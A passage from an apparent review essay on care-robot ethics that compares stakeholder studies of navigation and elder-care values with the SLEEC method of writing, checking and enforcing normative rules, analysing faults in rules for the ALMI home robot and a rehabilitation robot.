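Most of the elderly-home group preferred the standard planner in both ordinary situations. If the four missing participants all came from elderly homes and all chose yielding, the group would favour yielding in the busy hallway by seven to four, but would still reject it in the narrow pass by six to five. The hospital group also includes two robotics engineers. The remaining contrast is three people out of seven against one out of six in a single situation, which could easily be chance.

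The clearest change in the table is between situations. Of the 16 people, 12 chose the standard planner in the narrow pass and the yielding planner in the emergency. A designer can write a rule for this in advance, requiring the robot to get out of the way of someone who is rushing, if it can recognise rushing.

Only one person in the list is a patient, and that patient was the only member of the elderly-home group to choose yielding in the narrow pass. One case is not enough to draw conclusions from, but the "elderly care" verdict comes almost entirely from staff.

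The results also call for caution because everyone watched the same videos, so the study compared people who work or live in different places rather than the places themselves. The planners were also technically unequal. Nav2 had a map of the building, while the social momentum planner had trouble with walls, which Landuyt accepts explains some of its inefficiency in the hospital trials. The social momentum planner also often brought the robot within 45 centimetres of people, which he had defined as intruding into their intimate zone.

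### One specification for each setting

Landuyt proposes separate navigation guidelines for hospitals and care homes, and concludes that engineers should stop looking for a single ethical way for robots to navigate. In a hospital, the robot should keep a steady speed and hold its lane, on the assumption that people will adapt to it. In a care home, it should slow down near people, on the assumption that they cannot adapt.

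Using two modes is still specification in advance. The designers write both, and a tester can check each one before the robot arrives. Somebody then selects a mode at installation, or the robot switches by location. If contextual instability is real, it counts against using a single specification for all buildings, but not against writing one for each kind of building. Landuyt did not compare the two modes in a hospital and a care home, so he has no evidence on whether they work.

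The guidelines need another draft. Under them, the care-home robot should prefer stopping to manoeuvring, although care-home participants reportedly disliked it stopping and waiting. One table gives the care-home robot a wide safety margin and the hospital robot a narrow one, but a list about a page later reverses them. These look like slips, but an engineer who followed the wrong page would build a robot with the wrong margin. Anyone who reads both pages can find the mistake, which would be harder if the robot had learned its margin.

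### How far carers and residents disagree

Good care may differ between people in the same building, as it may between kinds of building. A 2024 Austrian study, *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, examined what good care means to those who give and receive it. The researchers accompanied seven care workers for four to eight hours each, then held six interviews with care workers. The abstract also lists six card workshops, but the methods section describes three, each with one care worker and one resident. Ten people in total took part in the interviews and workshops.

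The researchers built the cards from the parts of van Wynsberghe's framework but let participants supply their own values instead of starting from Tronto's. They arrived at five themes, including trust that grows through routine, negotiation between the people involved, and care workers' need to look after themselves. In the interviews, care workers often began by saying that good care depended on the particular person and practice.

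A designer can take "it depends" as a request for more conditions in the rules, while a care ethicist can take it as a warning that the conditions will never be complete. The Austrian study does not show which reading is right, because the researchers explored robots through six fictional vignettes and did not try out a robot. The workshops were also not designed for people with moderate or severe dementia, for whom the conditions may be hardest to write.

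*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* concerns one planned robot, which would find nursing-home residents, remind them of a therapy appointment and walk there with them. Its authors, Zhong and Schmiedel, recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They held interviews and two focus groups, and showed interviewees cards with 14 values drawn from earlier work. They ended up with 22 values, eight of which came from the participants. Participants mentioned competence most and individuality second. Individuality, meaning attention to a person's own needs and preferences, had not been on the cards.

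The residents disagreed about what the robot should do at their front doors. One thought that it should knock, come in and explain why it was there. Another said that it should not enter without permission. A single rule for the nursing home would therefore be wrong for one of them, but staff could settle this by asking each resident when setting up the robot.

Refusals are harder to specify. Everyone agreed that a resident may refuse therapy, but all the groups except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and that whether to add another two sentences depends on the situation. The therapist doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances. A designer can specify that the resident decides and set a maximum number of attempts, but would struggle to write down when a third attempt is kind and when it is nagging. If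 learning has an advantage over specification, it is probably in judgements like this.

One bystander gave a different argument for learning in use, based on privacy. This person said the robot should learn personal details through conversation because it is unsettling when a machine already has your address. The resident would then control which details the robot has. This argument holds even if designers can foresee every situation.

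The largest of these studies, *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), found less disagreement. It surveyed 298 health care workers, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four robots and rated them on seven-point scales. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or assisted with walking.

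The ratings varied slightly with the type of robot and, on most measures, between the two country groups. Robot type accounted for less than 2% of the variation in any rating, and country group for at most about 5%. Both groups gave the walking aid their highest ethical rating. In written answers, both groups raised many of the same concerns, such as dependability and human oversight, but interpreted and prioritised them differently.

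This suggests that designers can settle many requirements for everyone, and that the variation may lie mostly in how a robot carries out its task. It doesn't refute Landuyt, because people can agree that a delivery robot is acceptable and still disagree about how it should pass a wheelchair, and Londoño and colleagues did not ask about such details.

### Values that emerge over time

All these studies asked for people's views at a single point in time. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, argue that some ethical considerations, such as fairness, dependency and autonomy, emerge only as people and robots interact. They call these "interaction-driven values" and say that they change over time. Designers could therefore miss these values if they only consult stakeholders before the interaction begins.

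Dependency is the most convincing example. After a year with the robot Robbie, Brenda might find that she no longer knows how to manage without it. Neither a laboratory test nor an interview in the first week would reveal this.

However, the example supports the claim that dependency can emerge in use, but not the claim that designers can learn only then that it matters. Brenda could have said on day one that she did not want to become dependent on a machine, and a designer could have written a requirement to check for dependency every few months. Abbo and colleagues built a web tool that is meant to help researchers identify such values while they are designing a robot. It lists 26 topics under eight values, including physical dependence and emotional attachment, so a designer could identify these concerns before anyone uses the robot.

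They reviewed 43 publications and then held two small focus groups in which experts in ethics and philosophy discussed fictional scenarios, but they did not follow anyone who lived with a robot. Their argument is a good reason to keep checking a robot after installation, but it does not show that some values cannot be specified beforehand.

### Robots already at work in care homes

*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023), a review from Melbourne, is the best source here for evidence from use. It covers 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care and compares what happened in them with Tronto's values. The studies included 12 kinds of robot, and all reported the experiences of both residents and caregivers.

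The robots did some good. One man appreciated a robot greeting him by name every day, which nobody at the care centre did in the same way. But the robots were poor at detecting what people needed. When a resident told a robot he was worried that a nurse might have given him the wrong dose of medicine, it gave a dismissive answer. Some robots also made more work for staff, who had to type what one robot, Zora, said in conversations. An activity with Zora took two caregivers, one for the robot and one for the residents.

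The clearest failure of a fixed specification involved a robot that accompanied walking groups of people with dementia. Caregivers normally chose the route according to how the residents were that day and adjusted the pace as they walked. The robot had a programmed route and speed, so the caregivers had to follow the robot. This is much stronger evidence than a preference between videos, because the robot interfered with care that people had been giving well without it.

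Learning is only one possible solution, and a speed control and a choice of routes might have been enough. In other studies that Yuan and colleagues reviewed, people improved robots by hand. One team reprogrammed its robot to ask residents for their favourite songs and play them. In another home, caregivers designed games around the residents' preferences, and staff and residents used these more often than the researchers' applications. Yuan and colleagues recommend that designers keep revising robots during use and let caregivers customise them. They describe robots that learn from users as a more advanced step, but their cases do not show that such robots would do better.

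None of these studies compared the options directly. Researchers could do so by putting the same walking robot into several care homes with one fixed pace, a pace set for each home, a speed control for the caregiver, or a pace learned from the group, and seeing which version residents and caregivers were happiest with after six months. Until someone does this, the caregiver's speed control is the best default, because it is inexpensive and a tester can check its whole range before the first walk.

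## The ALMI home-care robot, whose rules are checked before deployment

A robot that watches for falls and fires is much harder to test than a speed control because the events that matter can happen in any order, and few testers would think to stage a fall one minute before a fire. Researchers at the University of York, with colleagues in Canada, have developed a way to write ethical requirements so that software can search through such combinations of events. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) build a full development process around this method and make the strongest current case that designers can specify a care robot's ethics in advance.

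Their example is ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), a project that prototyped a home robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot is a TIAGo, like the one Landuyt worked on. The project team chose the robot's two tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. In one, the robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by bringing the ingredients and reminding them of the steps. In the other, it calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor or there is a fire.

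The process has five stages:

1. The team lists what the robot can perceive and do.
2. Stakeholders turn ethical principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Software checks whether the rules are well formed, for instance whether any of them conflict.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot.
5. Software verifies that a model of the robot obeys the rules.

The team may return to an earlier stage as often as it needs to, but if it cannot complete a stage, it does not deploy the robot. This could happen because the stakeholders fail to agree, or because the robot would be useless without its intrusive parts. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling deployment for such reasons as a good result.

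### From capabilities to rules

The list of capabilities contains events and measures. Events, such as the arrival of meal time or the robot's call for help, happen at a particular moment. The robot looks up measures, such as whether the user is busy, when it needs them.

The team has to check this list of capabilities for ethical problems they could create and for any missing capabilities that ethical principles require. For example, a camera that detects falls also films visitors. A robot that detects a fall and phones for help can respect a refusal only if it can find out whether the person agrees to the call, so the researchers added a measure for assent.

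*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for writing the rules. A group that might include users, carers, lawyers and ethicists starts from principles such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm, with none ranked above the others. For each principle, they look for a proxy, something concrete that a robot can detect or do, such as assent for autonomy. They then write simple rules, look for ways each could go wrong, and add exceptions.

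Townsend and colleagues show how a rule gains exceptions, using the example of a robot that helps people get dressed. Under their first rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's autonomy, but the user might be undressed, so the researchers add an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Being overruled by a machine might badly upset the user, so they add a second exception under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

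A SLEEC rule expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm in the machine-readable form "when X then Y unless Z". The "unless" part, called a defeater, cancels or replaces the normal response.

One could object to the last defeater because highly distressed people may be least able to protect their own privacy, and the neighbours can now see in. Anyone in the group can read the rule and make that objection, which care staff could not do with the weights in Landuyt's robot.

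Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that the word "unless" must be used carefully. Logically, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" means only that the robot has no duty to open them if the user is undressed. It would break no rule by opening them anyway. Most people, though, would take the rule to forbid this. If the stakeholders want a prohibition, they have to add it after "in which case".

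### Three rules for ALMI

A SLEEC rule starts with a trigger, which is always an event. It may also have a guard, a condition on measures that must hold for the rule to apply. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts (the trigger) and a person is nearby (the guard). The rest of the rule consists of the response, often with a time limit, and any defeaters.

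Calinescu and colleagues list three rules for ALMI. In plain words they are:

- R1: When it is meal time, inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- R2: When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

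None of these rules has a guard. R2 also has no defeater, so the robot must call about a fire even if the user has refused the call. R3's defeater bans the call. Without that ban, a refusal would only remove the robot's duty to call, and the robot could still do so.

### The smoke alarm and the refused call

Suppose the user falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone. R3 bans the call until 12:04. At 12:01 the pasta pot boils dry and the smoke alarm sounds. R2 then requires a call by 12:03, so the robot cannot obey both rules.

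On these figures, the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds within about two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at 12:03, the robot can wait for the ban to end at 12:04 and still call before 12:05. (The figures come from the rules as Calinescu and colleagues list them. In their discussion they give the ban as three minutes, which would make the dangerous period one minute instead of two.)

They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot then always has time to call after the ban ends and before the smoke rule's deadline, so it can obey both rules.

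This removes the conflict but considerably weakens the protection for the person on the floor. From 12:01 onwards, the rule no longer protects her refusal, and the robot complies whether it calls at 12:02 or not at all. Someone who has slipped and wants time to get up without an ambulance crew in the kitchen now has one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire.

The repair also leaves open whether her refusal or the fire matters more. If the alarm sounds ten seconds after she refuses, the robot has to wait most of a minute before reporting the fire, because her refusal still counts. Most people would surely say that a fire overrides her refusal immediately.

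Adding "unless there is smoke" to the ban would not be enough. In the formal version of the language used in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), the robot checks a rule's exceptions when the rule is triggered. Here, that happens when the robot detects the person on the floor, and the alarm may come later. The rules conflict because both use the same event, a call to emergency support, so a better repair might be to split that call in two. If the robot could call the fire service separately from medical help, it could report the fire at once and still respect the refusal. The team would have to return to the first stage to add this capability, which the process allows.

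Software can prove that the shortened ban never conflicts with the smoke rule, but not that a refusal should last one minute. Getir Yaman and colleagues call the consistency check "validation", though it is only part of showing that the requirements are the right ones.

### The person who cannot answer

R3 has a second, more alarming fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the defeater applies and the robot must not call for the first four minutes. After that it may call, but no rule requires it to. The stakeholders wanted to respect people's choices, but their rule allows the robot to leave an unconscious person on the floor.

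Calinescu and colleagues repair this by adding a measure for whether the user is responsive. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained network to check for a reply. With both repairs, the new rule, R3', requires the robot to call emergency support within 4 minutes when a person is on the floor, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case the robot must not call within the next minute.

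| Person on the floor | Under R3 | Under R3' |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes, then no rule | No call for 1 minute, then no rule |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes, then no rule | Call within 4 minutes |

The change for the unresponsive person is a clear improvement, but it depends heavily on the network. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for a reply, it treats an unconscious person as someone who has responded without agreeing, and it no longer has a duty to call.

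The middle row also covers very different people. It includes both a man who says clearly that he is fine and wants to get up by himself and a woman who asks, "Where's my mother?" The second case is plausible because the robot is meant for users with cognitive impairments. Stakeholders could write another exception for it if engineers could supply a measure that distinguishes the two cases.

Other distinctions are easier for a robot to make. *Normative conflict resolution*, a 2025 York paper, deals with a care robot that must weigh a person's autonomy against the harm of a missed medicine. The right course depends partly on how urgent the medicine is. For Brian in New Hampshire, a rule might tell the robot to remind him later if he refuses his medicine, unless the medicine is critical, in which case it should call Brenda within 10 minutes. A pharmacist could label each medicine as critical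 or non-critical before the robot arrives. The rule would still give no guidance if Brian refused a non-critical pill ten days in a row.

### What the two checking methods can find

Calinescu and colleagues use a different method to find each of the faults in R3. They find the smoke-alarm conflict with a check based on process algebra, a mathematical notation for the sequences of events that a system allows. Software turns each rule into a process that requires some events and blocks others as a clock ticks, then explores what can happen when two of these processes run together. If the rules conflict, the processes reach a deadlock, where they cannot continue. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* describes a 2025 demonstration in which two of ALMI's rules deadlock in this way and a language model helps the people who wrote the rules to resolve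 the conflict.

This method handles timing well and also finds redundant rules, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. However, it compares rules two at a time and cannot detect when a consistent pair of rules defeats the robot's purpose.

The example of the unconscious person comes from a satisfiability check, which treats the rules as one logical formula and tests whether any sequence of events could make it true. Stakeholders can add their own statements to the formula. The rules are too restrictive if adding something the robot should be able to do leaves no sequence that makes the formula true, and they are insufficient if such a sequence exists after stakeholders add something the robot should never do.

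Feng and colleagues give an example of rules that are too restrictive. One rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. A robot can easily obey both, but it must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the stakeholders want it to stay with the user for half an hour, the rules prevent it from doing so.

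ALMI's meal rule, R1, shows how rules can be insufficient. If the user is busy at noon, R1 requires the robot to remind them to eat "later" but sets no deadline, so the user could go all afternoon without a reminder. A satisfiability check would produce this sequence of events as evidence, as long as somebody had entered the concern to be checked.

Feng and colleagues tested their tool on nine systems with 233 rules in total. ALMI had the most, with 39. Two technical and two non-technical stakeholders had written these rules and reviewed them by hand, yet in 30 seconds on a laptop the tool found three conflicts that arise only in particular situations. It also reported two ways the rules might be insufficient, one of which the stakeholders dismissed. They fixed the remaining problems mainly by adding four rules.

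That is good evidence that people miss conflicts that software can catch, but weaker evidence that the resulting rules are good. The eight stakeholders across the nine systems were all co-authors of the paper. They included an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, but no one took part as a care-home resident or a person with dementia. The tool also misses one class of conflict, in which a chain of rules leads to trouble even though no single response is blocked at the start.

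Some of the tool's findings also started arguments that it could not settle. In one case, the stakeholders had to discuss whether it is bad that patients can disconnect the sensors that track their health. The tool can show that the rules permit this, but the stakeholders must decide whether it is a fault or a right. They told Feng and colleagues that they would rather have had the tool while they were writing the rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a version for that purpose that lets people without technical training write and check rules in the same program.

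### Building the robot and checking the design

In the fourth stage, engineers use the rules both to train the robot and to restrain it. The training data include labelled examples of compliance and violation, such as falls in which the user did or did not give assent. The robot learns from these examples to recognise situations, but people write the norms. Once the robot is running, separate software components called guardrails monitor what it perceives and block actions that the rules forbid. Engineers can update a guardrail without retraining the whole robot, for example when the emergency protocol changes.

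Details are easily lost when a rule is translated into a guardrail. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for falls as preventing the call unless the person assents or something with higher priority applies, such as a smoke alarm. This description omits the test for responsiveness, so an engineer who followed it literally would bring back the fault that leaves an unconscious person without help. It also lets a fire override the person's refusal, which R3' does not. Both differences are probably just loose wording, but they show why the process needs a fifth stage.

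In that stage, engineers draw a model of the robot's software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a tool checks it against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a team that has accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The tool finds a sequence of events in which this breaks R3:

1. Meal time arrives. The user is not occupied, so the robot tells them about the meal.
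2. A minute later, the robot starts fetching ingredients and detects a person on the floor.
3. Three minutes pass before it abandons the fetching.
4. Two more minutes pass. It then establishes that the person agrees to a call, and calls.

The robot makes the call five minutes after detecting the fall, but the rule allows only four. Calinescu and colleagues describe the design as one in which the robot finishes its task first, but in this sequence it abandons the task partway through and still calls too late. The team now knows which events cause the delay and can correct the design before anyone falls. Ordinary testing might have missed the delay, because the robot would have responded immediately if a tester had staged a fall while it was idle.

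*The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) demonstrates the same kind of checking on a robot that helps people dress. In both cases the software checks a model of the design. Existing tools can translate a verified RoboChart model into code, which reduces the risk that the robot behaves differently from its model, but they cannot ensure that the camera detects someone lying behind the sofa. The four minutes in R3 start when the robot detects the person, so a robot that takes half an hour to detect a fall can still satisfy the rule.

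In their language, Getir Yaman and colleagues also treat a measure as a question whose answer is always available immediately, an assumption that is awkward in care. A thermometer can give a reading almost immediately, but a frightened person who has just hit her head may not respond right away when asked for her assent, and the robot may have to ask twice. Anyone certifying such a robot would need evidence about its perception as well as the proof about its design.

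### When a set of rules is complete

According to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), engineers need precise, consistent and complete requirements before they can verify an autonomous system, but what seems obviously reasonable to people in a situation is very hard to write down as a requirement. The York tools help a great deal with precision and consistency, but completeness is a different kind of problem because the checking starts from rules, purposes and worries that somebody has already thought of.

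Townsend and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater, and that the task of specifying a principle further is "by its very nature, incomplete". Even if someone could list all the exceptions, the rule would be too long to use. They cite Alan Turing's 1950 remark, also quoted by Calinescu and colleagues, that nobody can produce a set of rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

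The stakeholders have to stop refining the rules at some point. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when it is reasonably obvious that more refinement would add nothing relevant, or when it no longer makes the stakeholders more confident. This is sensible, but a group can also stop gaining confidence because its members cannot think of more cases. R3, for example, seems complete until someone considers a person who cannot answer. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and they call for formal stopping criteria, which do not yet exist.

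If the foresight claim is right and designers cannot predict every situation, that is a serious limitation but not a fatal one. The team can add a new defeater for each surprise and rerun the checks, which will also catch any earlier conflict that returns. The robot can also adapt without changing its rules. University of York's *Safe assistive care robots* describes the planning research behind ALMI, in which a robot adjusts its route in real time because people move about and furniture may be in unexpected places. The robot must still call within four minutes of detecting a fall, whichever route it takes.

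Calinescu and colleagues also concede that a user's social or cultural preferences may remain unknown until deployment. The language partly addresses this by allowing a rule to contain a constant whose value is left blank until somebody installs the robot. Getir Yaman and colleagues mention user preferences as one use for such constants. ALMI's designers could leave the length of the ban blank and ask each user how long the robot should respect a refusal after a fall.

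However, the ban would have to last less than two minutes. A longer ban would conflict with the smoke rule again, unless the designers have separated the two kinds of call. The designers can work out this limit before they meet any users, which is an advantage of specifying rules in advance. But the limit comes from the deadline for reporting a fire, not from how much a person minds being overruled.

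A blank in a rule also works only if the user can state the preference at installation. If the relationship claim is right, some preferences form only after the person has lived with the robot for a while. Calinescu and colleagues want robots to detect such changes and adjust their rules while keeping the guarantees established before deployment, which they list as an open problem. Engineers have always been able to revise a guardrail by hand, and a rehabilitation robot goes further by allowing its rules to be changed while it works. But any revision can bring back a conflict like the one between the smoke alarm and the refused call, so somebody has to run the checks again each time.

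## A rehabilitation robot whose rules can be changed while it works

Engineers can revise a robot's rules more easily if the rules are separate from the rest of its software. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The patients have diabetes and follow a strict diet and exercise programme. The robot shows them exercises, counts repetitions with its camera, reminds them about meals, and reads their heart rate and glucose trend from a smartwatch.

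Their software, SLEEC@run.time, applies nine ethical rules to the robot, each with a default response and exceptions, like ALMI's rules. De Sanctis and colleagues also note which principles each clause serves and which it sacrifices. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why the patient cannot eat yet, which they count as a loss of dignity and autonomy. If the patient's glucose is low, the robot instead provides an approved snack and informs the nurse. Anyone who later wants to change the rule can see which values it trades off.

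### A program that watches the robot

Run-time enforcement means that one program watches another while it runs and steps in to keep its behaviour within a specification. In SLEEC@run.time, the enforcement program works in a loop with four steps:

1. Monitor: it turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A temperature of 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm".
2. Analyse: it checks which rules apply under these conditions.
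3. Plan: it works out what those rules oblige the robot to do.
4. Execute: it translates the obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot, which carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

De Sanctis and colleagues describe this as steering the robot through three regions. In the "ethics-respectful" region, no rule applies. In the "ethics-critical" region, at least one rule applies, and the robot can return to the respectful region by doing what the rule requires. In the "ethics-disregarding" region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot return.

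These names sound more serious than their definitions. A patient who rests between exercises puts the robot in an ethics-critical state because the exercise rule then applies, although nobody has done anything wrong. A more serious problem is that finding no applicable rule is a good sign only if the rules are complete. De Sanctis and colleagues state this assumption and list incomplete rules as one way into the disregarding region. But the enforcement program cannot detect when the robot is in that region, because it finds no applicable rule both when all is well and when the patient has a problem that nobody wrote a rule for.

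### Which exception wins

In plain words, the exercise rule is:

- When a patient is not exercising during training time, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage them,
- unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask them on the tablet how they want to go on,
- unless the exercises have caused physical trouble, in which case tell them that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

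Suppose a patient stops after six of her ten squats. The first exception holds, so the robot encourages her. She still doesn't move, so the second exception also holds, and the robot asks whether she wants to rest, stop or continue. If her knee also hurts, all three exceptions hold, and the robot suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

The last exception takes precedence in this case only because the earlier ones hold too. De Sanctis and colleagues follow the logic of Troquard and colleagues, in which each exception is nested in the one before it. The program checks the exceptions in order, stops at the first one that does not hold, and skips the rest.

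ALMI's rule language works differently. As Calinescu and colleagues describe it, the last exception whose condition is true wins, whether or not the earlier ones hold. The same exercise rule would therefore treat patients in physical trouble differently under the two systems:

| Patient in physical trouble | SLEEC@run.time | ALMI's rule language |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all repetitions | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |
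| Fell short, not yet encouraged | Encourage | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Fell short, already encouraged | Suspend and alert the nurse | Suspend and alert the nurse |

A patient who finishes her set in pain thus sees the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot first finds out whether a patient has merely lost motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary software, rather than its ethical rules, should deal with severe physical problems. This division is reasonable, but the enforcement program's tasks override the robot's own plans. If the ordinary software signals that the session should stop just as the enforcement program sends an order to encourage the patient, the engineers need to have decided beforehand which takes priority.

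The mealtime rule has the same structure, with a more worrying result. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds him. If he is asleep, it wakes him gently, and alerts the nurse if he has not woken within five minutes. If he is in REM sleep, it leaves him asleep and informs the nurse. Under the final exception, it alerts the nurse if he is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Because the exceptions are nested, this last one applies only if he is in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk is only reminded to eat.

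### What the tests covered

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions and worked out which obligation the rules should produce for each one. The program gave the expected obligation every time. The robot received it in 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is easily fast enough for coaching.

The researchers simulated the conditions on a Turtlebot 4, a small wheeled robot, so no camera had to recognise a squat. The enforcement program ran on a separate computer. They chose this robot partly to keep perception from influencing the results and partly because its limited computing power made the test more demanding.

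The tests show only that the program follows the rules as written, because the expected answers came from the same rules. If a test case included a patient who was in pain after completing a full set, the program passed by showing her the next exercise.

Speed is unlikely to limit the number of rules. In another experiment, with 110 artificial rule sets, running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A set as large as the rehabilitation robot's took about 3 milliseconds to run, and some sets with around 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds.

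De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real robot, a humanoid called ARI made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user on its tablet how to proceed. The prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it lacks the one-minute rest.

To validate the rules, they interviewed four academics, who all work in fields related to computer science and have published on SLEEC rules. The interviews did improve the rules. One academic, for example, helped add a rule that the robot encourages patients who complain of tiredness while exercising, unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

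The interviews included no patients or nurses, although four of the nine rules have the robot alert or inform a nurse. A diabetes nurse might have asked why none of the training rules mentions blood sugar, which exercise can lower. A patient might have said she does not want encouragement every time she says she is tired.

### Asking the patient

A robot can sometimes resolve a conflict between norms by asking the person concerned. At the start of a session, a patient may want the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm for safe exercise. The robot should then ask permission to keep the door open. If the patient agrees, the session starts. If the patient refuses, the robot closes the door and alerts the nurse, and the session does not start. The patient makes the choice at run-time, but the designers wrote both outcomes in advance, so a tester can check each one.

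As printed, though, the rule does not work, because its final exception has the robot do nothing if "permission was not asked". This condition is always true at first, so the robot never asks. De Sanctis and colleagues presumably meant "already asked". If the tested version has the same error, all 750 tests would still have given the expected results.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, consider a patient who refuses medicine. Despite the title, the robot does not talk the conflict through with the patient. People decide beforehand whether respecting autonomy or preventing harm takes priority, and the robot carries out their rules:

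- If the medicine is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, administer it and call for support within one minute.
- If it is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, do the same within two hours.
- If it is not critical, such as a vitamin, do not administer it, and count the refusal.
- After ten refusals in a row, call for support and reset the counter.

The last rule would determine what Robbie, the robot in New Hampshire, should do if Brian refused his vitamins ten days running. The first rule is much harder to accept, because it has the robot give medicine to someone who has just refused it. Many carers would surely prefer the robot to call for support and leave the medicine to a human, but it cannot, because the formal version treats giving the medicine and calling for support as a single action. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that any of these choices is right,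 and they leave consultation with stakeholders to future work.

A rule's meaning can also change when it is translated into formal terms. In words, the robot waits two hours before giving a less urgent medicine, but the formal version requires it to act within two hours, so it could give the medicine immediately.

De Sanctis and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a more ambitious dialogue in which the robot and the user negotiate what the robot should do or how. This would reflect the relationship claim more fully, because the patient could propose something the designers had not listed.

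### Editing rules and learning them

SLEEC@run.time stores its rules separately from the robot's own software, so someone can upload a new version of the rules while the robot is running without changing that software. De Sanctis and colleagues report no trial in which anyone changed a rule during a session. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) does offer evidence from outside care that robots can adapt to rules that researchers introduce at run-time.

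People can edit the rehabilitation robot's rules while it works, but the robot does not learn them, because it never writes or changes a rule itself. If it encourages a hundred patients who turn out to be in pain, it will encourage the next one too, until a person notices and rewrites the rule. Its behaviour varies during a session because the rules depend on conditions that change, such as whether the patient has finished her repetitions. Other parts of its software could learn, for instance to count squats more accurately, without changing the rules.

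Editing the rules therefore addresses the foresight claim better than the relationship claim, because what a patient and a nurse work out between them affects the robot only after someone writes it as a rule.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' proposed design, experts on SLEEC rules write and revise them, and an administrator configures the system and inspects its logs. Patients and nurses have no editing role, although the rules are supposed to be adjustable to individual users' values. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* that separating norms from code lets people who cannot program define the norms. A nurse could do this, but she could not add a new kind of response by herself, because in their system a developer has to program a response for every exception. Some limits on editing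 are desirable. A patient should probably be able to turn off the encouragement, but a visiting relative should not be able to remove the alert to the nurse.

Even a sensible edit can go wrong. If a nurse wants the robot to alert her whenever exercise causes physical trouble, the obvious edit is to move that exception to the top of the exercise rule. Because the exceptions are nested, the robot would then consider encouragement only for patients in trouble, and a healthy patient who fell short would see the next exercise without encouragement.

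She could ask for a separate rule instead, under which the robot suspends the session and alerts her whenever exercise causes trouble. But the old rule would still apply, so if a patient finished her set in pain, the robot would have to both suspend the session and show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues describe checks that would catch this contradiction only if somebody had listed the two actions as incompatible, as they did for opening and closing the door. Adding the separate rule works if the old one is also restricted to patients who are not in trouble.

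Someone therefore has to check the whole set of rules again after any edit. *LEGOS-SLEEC* could also test whether the new set is insufficient or too restrictive, if someone first translates the nested exceptions correctly. The computation is quick, since Feng and colleagues needed only 30 seconds for ALMI's 39 rules, but the human work takes longer. If the new rule mentions a condition that the robot cannot yet detect, engineers have to build and test a way to detect it. They also have to decide what the rule means in physical terms. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* notes that a ban on entering an area might apply to an object's centre or to its entire footprint. Someone should also ask patients and staff whether the new rule is a good one.

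A proof that nine rules never conflict no longer applies when one of them changes. An edit does less to weaken the evidence about the enforcement program, because a program that has applied one set of rules correctly will probably apply the next set correctly too. If people repeat the checks before they upload an edit, they get a new guarantee for the new rules.

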